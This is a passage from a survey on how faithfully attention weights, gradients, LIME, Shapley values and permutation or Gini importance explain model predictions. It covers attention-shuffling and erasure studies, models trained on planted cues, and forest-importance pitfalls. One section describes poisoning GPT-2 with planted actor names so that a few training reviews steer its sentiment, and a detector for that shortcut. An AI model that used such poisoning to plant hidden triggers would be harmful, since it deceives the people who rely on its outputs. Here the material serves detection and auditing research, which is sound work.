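Jain and Wallace then kept the words' vectors fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In the film review containing "waste", the predicted probability moved by only 0.006. Across the data sets, they found many texts in which one word had a very large weight but shuffling made little difference.

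They also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the weights are on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive was still 1%.

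The exception was patients with diabetes. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output considerably, and the search found no very different weights that preserved the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the summary are near-certain signs of the disease, and the predicted probability drops if those words lose attention weight.

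For an auditor, the alternative weights are weaker evidence than the correlations, because "waste" was never removed from the text. As the earlier three-word example showed, two sets of weights can give the same output for one text but different outputs when a word changes.

### Erasing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items instead. They trained networks to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings in reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Half of the networks had one attention layer over all the words, and the other half computed attention over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. They trained three versions of each design, one with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes in only a few neighbouring words, and one with no encoder.

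To erase an item, they set its weight in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. For example, if three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, erasing the first leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The test is deliberately easy for attention to pass, because it measures only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors entering that layer, not what the encoder did to those vectors beforehand.

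Attention passed the simplest test, since erasing the most attended item nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two items usually had similar weights. But the effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the recurrent networks that attend to sentences, erasing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, although the texts averaged between 4 and 16 sentences.

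Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. Redundancy also limits what an auditor can conclude from erasure. If two sentences in a letter reveal that the applicant is a woman, erasing only one may change nothing, even though the model relies on that information. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem for parts of a network: removing one of two parts that do the same job has little effect, but removing both has a large one.

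Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should achieve this with few erasures. They compared four orders:

- descending attention weight
- random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the weight

Erasing items in order of attention often changed the predicted class sooner than erasing them in random order, but it usually took more erasures than following the gradient order. In ten of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. One likely reason is that the gradient, unlike attention, can be negative, so items that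 lower the predicted class's probability are erased last.

In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, although multiplying the two often worked better than either alone. These networks also needed far fewer erasures. Networks with convolutional encoders needed more, and those with recurrent encoders needed the most, which suggests that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words across many vectors. These results agree with Jain and Wallace's results for an averaging encoder.

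For some networks, the typical text kept its predicted class until nearly every item was gone. The items with tiny attention weights were enough to sustain the prediction by themselves, although a reader who saw a chart with a few tall bars and perhaps hundreds of tiny ones would assume that the tall bars explained it. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a group of words just because each has a low weight.

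### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the experiments with alternative weights but found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing.

**Attention weights are not free parameters.** A trained network computes its weights from the text with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any single network would produce all these replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network $a$ to match the predictions of the original network $b$ while giving different weights. For each text, it minimized

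$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' predictions, and the second measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making those weights differ.

Such networks exist. On IMDB, one had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average, and it classified the reviews equally well. On the diabetes task, a network with a similar divergence, 0.646, had an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that people can easily manipulate attention weights, but that Jain and Wallace's method considerably exaggerates how easily.

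Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that many sets of attention weights will give the same result for a text, but argue that attention can still provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one. They add that much depends on what people want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its output. An auditor needs a faithful explanation, and a plausible but unfaithful one may do more harm than none, because it gives the auditor no reason to look further.

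**Tests of attention need baselines.** Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed their attention weights by giving every word in a text the same weight. F1 barely changed for two news tasks, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They excluded both from further tests because a network that does not need its attention weights provides little evidence about attention in general. The exclusion removed the data set with the lowest correlations but kept IMDB, where equal weights reduced F1 from 0.902 to 0.879. An auditor may not know whether a network needs its attention weights, since the software prints the same kind of chart either way.

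They also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points. The copies had similar attention weights on a set of short film-review sentences, but for patients without diabetes the weights varied so much that the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found no longer looked unusual.

Finally, they tested whether the weights contain useful information by transferring them to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows the network's F1 score with weights from four sources.

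| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The network trained to give different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than its own weights did. Weights from the network trained to differ were much worse on every task except anemia. Learned attention therefore tends to pick out words that are useful for predicting the label. But this test does not show that the original network relies on those words, because it does not change any word to see how that network responds.

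The debate considerably weakens the argument from alternative weights, although Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that such weights exist for some tasks. The modest correlations still hold. Serrano and Smith's erasure results also hold, because they compare attention with other rankings within the same trained network and do not depend on invented weights.

### Clinical notes

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the correlation and alternative-weight tests on hospital notes. They used intensive-care records to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 medical conditions, and they used records of 7,174 patients from another hospital to predict complications after hip or knee surgery. The notes averaged between 2,600 and 3,900 words and symbols per patient, so it was hard to check by eye what mattered in them.

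Adding attention to a recurrent network raised the AUC (the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't) from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year and from 0.66 to 0.79 for complications after knee surgery, so the objection that attention was superfluous doesn't apply to these networks. Yet the correlations with gradients were no better than before, ranging from 0.24 to 0.49 with the recurrent encoder and from 0.55 to 0.89 with an encoder that processes each word separately.

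Jain and colleagues could usually change the attention weights without changing the prediction. This held for every encoder, including the simple one, whose weights agreed well with gradients. A network can therefore fail the test of alternative weights even if its attention ranks words much as gradients do, which is another reason for an auditor to rely less on that test.

They also replaced the learned weights with weights from a different model. A logistic regression on word counts gave each word a score for how strongly it predicts the outcome, and a softmax turned the sizes of these scores into attention weights. When they put these weights into the trained recurrent network, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the medical conditions, but rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee surgery. The new weights often differed greatly from the learned ones.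 A doctor could thus have seen two quite different charts from networks of similar accuracy, though the networks may not have given each patient the same prediction.

### Calibrating attention in language models

Despite these findings, many studies still treat attention weights as signs of one token's influence on another, and many visual tools encourage this (*LLMs Explain't*, 2026). Kadem and Zheng hold that attention charts are useful for forming hypotheses, but that only an intervention can show which patterns affect a model's behaviour.

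In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used interventions to find out which attention weights to trust. They wanted to identify the parts of a prompt that led a language model to write a given sentence. They counted a part as influential if removing it made the model much less likely to write that sentence. Measuring this directly takes dozens of extra runs per sentence, whereas the model computes its attention weights anyway.

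The usual shortcut is to average a token's attention over all heads and layers. In earlier work on the same problem, this average predicted the effects of removal well for some models but very badly for others. In the 2025 study, it did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft. In one example, the model was given a report of a football game and correctly answered that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. Averaged attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token, even though one head in the 19th layer had focused on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the player's three field goals. Other heads had focused on unrelated parts of the report.

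Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore give each head its own coefficient. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), scores a part $s$ of the prompt as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the part, averaged over the tokens of the sentence that the model wrote. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much that head counts. Plain averaging is the special case in which all coefficients are equal.

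The coefficients come from experiments on the model:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts and let the model respond to each.
2. For each response, block a random half or so of the prompt's tokens, so that no head can attend to them, and record the probability that the model would still write the same sentence. Repeat this with 32 random selections.
3. Start with equal coefficients and adjust them until the total score of the tokens left in the prompt correlates as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1.
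4. For any new response, apply the fitted coefficients to the attention weights. This step needs no further removals.

Suppose a model with two heads reads an applicant's letter. The first head gives "she" a weight of 0.30 and a comma 0.05, while the second gives "she" zero and the comma 0.60. Averaging the heads scores "she" at 0.15 and the comma at 0.325. If the first head's weights predict how the output changes when tokens are removed, and the second head's hardly do, the coefficients might be 2 and 0.1. Multiplying each head's weights by its coefficient and adding the results scores "she" at 0.60 and the comma at 0.16. A head that mostly attends to an attention sink can likewise get a coefficient near zero.

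Removing random groups of tokens also helps detect reliance on redundant words. Suppose a letter contains three words that each reveal the applicant's sex, and the model needs only one of them. Deleting any one of the three doesn't change the output, so a leave-one-out test would miss them all. If each token has a one-half chance of being removed, all three are missing in an eighth of the trials, and the output then changes. A linear formula fitted directly to this letter's output would assign each word a quarter of the full effect, because the other two are both missing a quarter of the time.

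Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers from Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested it on a reasoning model from DeepSeek, where they traced the final answer back to the reasoning the model had written first. They measured how far the probability of a sentence dropped after they removed the five highest-scoring parts of the text, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as running at least 32 removals for each new response. The coefficients worked almost as well when the training prompts came from a general collection instead of the task being tested.

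The calibration requires about 64,000 runs of the model (2,000 × 32). After that, scoring a response took less than half the time of a single run. Compared with 32 removals per response, the method uses less computation overall after roughly 2,000 responses. An auditor who wants to check a few hundred letters would do better to remove the words directly, while a company that monitors every response could save a lot of computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images. For a model with 32 layers and 36 heads, it uses 1,152 average attention values to predict the effect of blocking a region of the image.

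Attention weights can thus provide a useful signal with little computation once someone has calibrated them against interventions on the same model. Even then, a low score does not prove that the model ignores a word. The formula adds up separate contributions, so it misses effects that occur only when certain words appear together. The tests also measure average performance over hundreds of ordinary examples. If only a few heads carry information about sex, and sex rarely matters in the training prompts, the fit is unlikely to give those heads large coefficients. An auditor could reduce this risk by including prompts in which sex might matter, and by checking low scores by removing the words directly.

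Removal also differs slightly from the test the auditor needs, which is to replace "she" with "he". Blocking "she" compares the original letter with one that has a gap. If the model treats the gap as it treats "she", blocking the word has no effect, but changing it to "he" might.

### A forecasting model that passed a masking test

In some models, attention weights do well without calibration. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) describes a network that forecasts the next measurements of patients in intensive care, such as heart rate or blood acidity. For each of 37 variables in one data set, the network uses the latest value, the recent trend and the time since the last measurement. One attention mechanism combines the latest values and another combines the trends.

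To test whether the weights were faithful, Joshi and Hauskrecht masked variables as Serrano and Smith had done, by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Masking the three most attended variables for each forecast raised the average squared error from a baseline of about 0.0023 to about 0.044, nearly 20 times as much. Masking the three least attended changed the error by about 0.00001, or half a percent of the baseline. The effect varied between forecasts. Masking the top three raised the error by only 19% for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, but more than a hundredfold for blood oxygen saturation.

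The network's design helps explain the good result. Each vector entering the attention mechanism describes only one variable, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, so the label on each weight is accurate. The weights depend on which variable the network is forecasting, the time since each measurement and whether a measurement exists, but not on the measured value. Changing a value therefore does not change the weights, unlike in the earlier example, where replacing "they" with "she" sharply increased the word's weight.

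The test is less demanding than Serrano and Smith's, though. It compares only the top three variables with the bottom three, and includes no random or gradient ranking that might have done better. Removing vectors with almost no weight will also barely change a weighted sum, unless those vectors are very long. Like permutation importance, the test measures only the effect on accuracy.

The attention weights also leave out the main way a variable affects its own forecast. The network starts from the variable's latest measured value and adds a correction from each of its two attention mechanisms. For one patient with a creatinine level of 8.89 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function, it forecast 9.34, and the corrections contributed only 0.37 and 0.08 of this. Masking creatinine in both mechanisms would still leave the 8.89 in the forecast, so an auditor who saw a weight of zero for creatinine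 could not conclude that the model had ignored the measurement.

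## Models trained to depend on a known cue

In the attention experiments described so far, nobody knew beforehand which inputs a network relied on, so when attention weights disagreed with gradients or with word removal, any of the three could have been wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data that the model has to use. This kind of experiment comes closest to the auditor's question. A low importance score for the cue is then an error, and an auditor who trusted the score would wrongly clear the model.

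### How to make sure that a model uses a cue

Adding a cue to the training data does not guarantee that a model will use it. Suppose a cancer centre stamps the date on its X-rays, and most of its patients have cancer. A model trained on these images may use the stamp, but it may instead rely on the tumours, in which case a low score for the stamp would be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier test, in which the background of each photograph matched the animal in it perfectly. A network trained on these photographs did well with only the background, only the animal or both, so high accuracy did not show which of them it used.

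Their own method takes away the alternatives:

1. Give every case a new label at random, for example by tossing a coin. Nothing in the original data now predicts the label.
2. Insert a feature that reveals the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image.
3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new cases. If the accuracy is high, the model must be using the inserted feature.

In the general version, each case keeps its original label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that ignores the inserted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when a coin toss decides the label. Luck could raise its accuracy slightly on a small test set, but 970 correct answers out of 1,000 would be about 30 standard deviations above the expected 500.

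The importance measure then has to pass a simple test. If $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $F$ is the set of inserted features, their share of the total importance is

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect model, this share should be close to 1. The set $F$ must include every place where the cue could appear, because a model can also use the cue's absence. If only positive images have a watermark, an empty corner is a good reason to answer "negative".

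### The choice between "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues applied this method to attention weights using 12,000 beer reviews, 1,000 of them for testing. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network, closely based on Wiegreffe and Pinter's, had a recurrent encoder and one attention layer. Its accuracy was over 97%.

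This accuracy also shows how strongly the network relied on the articles. Swapping all the articles in a review produces the text the network would have received if the coin had landed the other way. The network's error rates on the two versions average at most 3%, so it classifies both versions correctly for at least 94% of reviews. For those reviews, the swap reverses its prediction.

Yet the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention. An auditor who saw these weights would have no reason to suspect that the articles decided nearly every prediction. In the charts, the articles at most stood out from their immediate neighbours.

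A harder test included misleading articles. In one version of the data, only the articles in the first half of a review revealed the label, and those in the second half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". Another version reversed the two halves. The researchers trained 11 networks on each version, and all of them were over 97% accurate. The table shows the average share of attention, with the share of words in brackets.

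| Articles that reveal the label | Attention to these articles | Attention to misleading articles | Attention to other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% (7.9%) | none in the data | 89.7% (92.1%) |
| First half only | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half only | 12.0% (3.8%) | about 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

When only the second half mattered, the articles there had a share of the importance about three times their share of the words, but so did the irrelevant articles in the first half. An auditor could have wrongly flagged the articles in the first half as easily as correctly flagged those in the second.

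The results also varied greatly between training runs. When only the first half mattered, the useful articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. The first network the researchers trained put nearly all its attention on these articles, but the pattern did not persist in the others. One run at 93% and ten at about 8% would produce almost exactly these figures. A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported that attention identified the useful articles.

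As in the earlier experiments, the recurrent encoder probably explains much of the failure, because it can carry the information that a review uses *the* from an article to all the other positions. Zhou and colleagues also tested "rationale" models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly in the simple test, but in the harder test they still included some misleading articles.

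### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

Measures that test the model more directly also have trouble with planted cues. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with random labels. The cue was a blur, a change in brightness or colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. They computed saliency maps, which show how important each part of an image is, for the 70 classifiers with an accuracy above 95%. None of the five methods consistently assigned nearly all the importance to the cue's area. Shapley values did best, averaging 69% when that area covered 40% of the image. The maps also showed a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a model made a negative prediction.

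In text, success depends on the form of the cue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to film reviews and online comments and compared three kinds of shortcut:

- a single word that determines the label
- a word that determines the label only if a second word is also present
- a pair of words whose order determines the label

The researchers kept the original reviews and added examples with the shortcut, which made the data sets 20% larger. To check that the models used the shortcut, they tested them only on texts that contained it. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for models trained without the shortcut.

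Their results, which do not cover attention weights, show how much even better-founded measures depend on the model and the settings. The table gives precision on IMDB film reviews. For a two-word shortcut, precision is the share of the two top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, so 0.50 typically means that the method found only one of the shortcut's words. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from an uninformative text to the real one.

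| Method | Recurrent network: single word | Word in context | Ordered pair | BERT: single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from unknown or masked words | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
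| Integrated gradients, starting from padding | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A gradient has one component for each number in a word's vector, and the analyst has to combine these into a single score. For BERT, taking the length of the gradient finds the single shortcut word almost every time, while averaging the components finds it less than half the time, because positive and negative components cancel. Changing the starting point of integrated gradients from masked words to padding lowers the precision from 0.99 to 0.28. A method that scores perfectly on single words can still do poorly on harder cases. For the recurrent network, gradient times input drops from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut word counts only if another word is present.

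Each figure comes from a single trained model. Since attention to articles varied so much between runs, small differences in this table may not mean much.

### Actor names in GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue and traced how it moved through the model. They trained GPT-2 to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering about 0.3% of the training reviews (roughly 72). For testing, they replaced the actor's name in each review with one of these two names.

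The few planted reviews had a large effect. The model classified 84% of positive reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54% with the name it had seen in negative reviews. Changing only the name therefore altered its prediction for at least 30% of positive reviews. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

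The researchers used path patching to find the parts of the model responsible. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length and gender. They copied the activation of one component from the second run into the first and measured how the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" changed. Only a few attention heads had a large direct effect. Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest, and heads 10 and 6 in layer 10 had smaller effects. Earlier parts of the network, especially the non-attention part of the first layer, added information to the name's vector, which the heads used to push the prediction toward a label.

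As a check, the researchers ran the model with a neutral name in the input and patched in only this pathway from a run with the planted name. For positive reviews, the planted name had lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, and the patch reproduced 11 of those points. More than 40% of the effect must therefore have come through other pathways.

In this model, attention did respond to the cue, at least in the right place: head 2 in layer 11 gave more attention to planted names than to neutral ones. Eshuijs and colleagues built a detector, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), on this finding. It first selects the heads whose output favours one label strongly, then scores token $i$ as

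$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i} \cdot LD\!\left(x_i^{l-1} W_{VO}^{l,h}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of selected heads and $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$ from the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The second factor applies the head's matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ to the token's vector $x_i^{l-1}$ to get the output the head would produce, and measures how much this output favours one label over the other.

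Suppose a selected head gives a comma an attention weight of 0.5 and an actor's surname 0.4. Before weighting, the head's output from the comma would shift the label score by 0.1, and its output from the surname would shift it by −3. HTA multiplies each shift by the attention weight, so the comma scores 0.05 and the surname −1.2. HTA therefore ranks the surname far above the comma, even though the comma gets more attention.

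The researchers tested whether the scores could separate planted names from random ones. HTA and LIME both did this better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups than LIME, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and it needed one run of the model per text, while LIME needed 3,000. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average. Switching off the selected heads reduced that loss to 6 points and hardly affected accuracy on reviews with their original names. For negative reviews, however, the model still relied on the misleading name, which lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

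HTA can mislead auditors when a model reads a whole sentence before it forms a judgment. The result may end up in the vector of the final full stop, and HTA would then give the full stop a high score. With the rating "4/10", HTA scored "10" higher than "4", because the meaning of the rating is clear only once the model has read both numbers. The "4" could therefore get a low score and still affect the judgment.

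### Where attention finds the cue

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 to tell whether the sum was odd or even. In most of the training sequences, the largest number and the sum were both odd or both even, so a model could do well by looking only at the largest number. The models' ordinary attention weights followed this shortcut closely.

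When this shortcut worked for 90% of the training examples, all 30 models with one layer and one head became stuck on it and put 98.7% of their attention on the largest number. When the shortcut worked for only half of the examples and was therefore useless, that share was 11.4%. Among models with two layers and two heads, the 23 that learned the true rule at some point in training finished with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for the seven that never did. These figures come from one fixed test sequence, and nobody changed the weights to see whether the models' behaviour would change.

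A different shortcut in the same study, where the first number in the sequence rather than the largest usually matched the answer, gave the opposite result. Only 2 of 30 models with one layer and one head ever learned the true rule, and the rest relied on the first number. Yet average attention to the first position peaked at only 0.10 during training, less than an equal split across the five numbers and the two markers around them would give. When the researchers switched attention off, accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on sequences where the shortcut misleads, so attention carried the cue despite the low weight. Chou and Hoang suggest that the model encoded this shortcut in its embeddings, the initial vectors that represent the tokens, which would let a small attention weight pass on a strong signal.

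A model that uses the largest number as a shortcut has to find that number, which can be anywhere in the sequence, and a large weight is a simple way to select it. The first number is always in the same place, so a model that uses it can mark it in other ways. Both kinds of model had a single layer and a single head, so no earlier layer could mix the numbers together. An auditor therefore can't assume that a simple network's weights are reliable, because their reliability also depends on how the network picks out the cue.

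*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like another success. The researchers gave models prompts containing a few solved examples and put a cue, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", at the end of the examples with one label. The models used these cues without further training. On one set of film reviews, the larger of two GPT-2 models fell from 63% to 22% accuracy when the word appeared in reviews with the other label. Adding the cues to the prompt but not to the test reviews changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points on three data sets, so the cues had not simply made the examples less useful.

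The paper then reports that the models give considerable "attention" to the planted words. Tang and colleagues calculated this attention score by masking each word and measuring how the model's performance changed. The result therefore supports using ablation to find shortcuts in prompts, but it is not evidence that attention weights can find them.

### Whether people notice a cue they were not told about

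The researchers in these experiments knew which cue to look for, but an auditor may face a misleading cue that nobody has identified. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice such a cue. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers had told only one group of participants about possible shortcuts.

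Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control condition, only the predictions. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image and shows the average as a map. TCAV measures how sensitive a class prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

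| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, no group clearly rejected the models that used a shortcut. SmoothGrad and TCAV had some effect, because their users rated these models one point lower than the sound ones, while people without explanations rated both the same. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a model rated 3 might still be used. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rated the shortcut models below 3.

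The researchers also compared the explanations, using networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. In one version of the data, every image of one age group carried a hospital tag. The researchers confirmed which networks relied on the tag by adding it to other images and counting how often the prediction switched to that group. They then scored how similar each gradient map was to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure on which two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. The maps scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for those that did not. For the dog breeds, the maps scored higher for networks that did not rely on the tag, 0.76 against 0.71. A bright spot on the tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it, and could easily have led an auditor to raise a false alarm. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps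 hardly showed it even for networks that relied on it, scoring 0.21 for bone age.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information that people fail to see. Using pictures of simple shapes, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, for each of three cues. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on explanations from networks it had not seen. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with importance maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even with pictures that did not contain the cue.

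An auditor could not easily use this result. The classifier learned from dozens of networks that relied on the same cue as the test networks, so it had more help than a person who receives one model and no hint about what might be wrong with it. The study does show that the weak ratings in the user study do not prove the explanations were uninformative.

### How closely planted cues resemble natural ones

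Planted cues should be easier to detect than natural ones because most of them predict the label perfectly, while natural cues are usually right only some of the time. If an importance measure misses a cue that decides at least 94% of predictions, there is little reason to expect it to find one that decides 1%. Weaker cues can still do harm. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points even when one in five reviews with a planted name had the opposite label.

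In another way, the article test was unusually hard for attention. Articles occur throughout a review and any one of them reveals the label, so a network could probably do the task with equal weights on all words, without learning to focus on the articles. A network may need to attend to a natural cue that appears only once in a long text, as with the largest number in a sequence. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded tasks that a network can do with equal weights, and by that standard the article test might not count against attention in general.

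Some planted cues are also artificial in form. Bastings and colleagues used made-up words, which a model might process differently from ordinary language. To reduce this risk, they inserted single words from the two-word shortcuts into other texts without changing the label. Similar shortcuts occur in natural text. Models trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough and the order matters. Tang and colleagues found that models can also use a Shakespearean style as a shortcut. A chart with one bar per word could not show this clearly, because no single word defines a style.

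Planted cues are more like a hospital's watermark than like sex or race. The labels are random, so they are unrelated to the rest of the data, and the researchers insert the cue independently of that data too. A lending model can use both the sex field and its proxies, and none of these experiments measured how an importance score divides credit between them.

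## How importance scores are used on real data and in audits

With real data, researchers rarely know what a model ought to rely on, but some columns should not matter. One example is the arbitrary number assigned to each passenger in the *Titanic* passenger list, a standard teaching data set. HWR Berlin's *Variable Importance in Random Forests*, a university blog post, describes a forest of 200 trees that predicts who survived from age, sex, ticket class and this number. Gini importance, the usual form of MDI for classification, ranked the passenger number second. It did so again after the numbers were shuffled at random, so the high rank didn't depend on any clue about survival in the original numbering.

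The number did not score as important under permutation importance, computed on out-of-bag cases. The post then adds a made-up body weight for each passenger, drawn at random around an average of 70. This column also scored as important under Gini importance, while permutation importance was negative for both useless columns.

One of the trees shows how passenger number gains importance. The tree first separates the third-class passengers, of whom 121 survived and 375 died, and then splits them at passenger number 10, with five people on one side and 491 on the other. This lowers the impurity, here $p(1-p)$ with $p$ as the share of survivors, from 0.184 to 0.183. A split by sex would have lowered it to 0.159, a drop about 20 times as large by the counts in the post. The tree probably didn't split by sex because the algorithm considered only two randomly drawn features at each node. Ticket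 class couldn't divide a group that was all third class, which left few alternatives to passenger number. Passenger number also has new cut points available at nearly every later node, which is why identifiers accumulate so much importance in total.

The passenger number also scored too highly in h2o, another machine-learning library, and storing it as a category instead of a whole number made the problem worse. A conditional inference forest and a gradient-boosted model were robust to it. *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* describes a similar failure in a forest that predicts how much interest a property listing attracts. The forest has at least five cases per leaf, and its default scores rank a column of random numbers above the bedroom and bathroom counts, which, like sex, take only a few values.

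scikit-learn's own version of the *Titanic* test, *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, adds two random columns to the passenger list, one with a different number for every passenger and one with only three categories. MDI ranked the random numbers among the most important features, far above the random categories. Permutation importance, computed on passengers the random forest was not trained on, ranked sex and ticket class highest and put both random columns close to zero.

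Permutation importance ranked both random columns much higher on the training passengers than on new passengers. The forest was the same in both tests, so it had learned to use the random columns, although they didn't help with new passengers. Requiring at least 20 passengers per leaf reduced the random columns' importance in both tests. An auditor therefore can't conclude from near-zero permutation importance on new cases that a forest ignores a feature.

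### Which score the software returns

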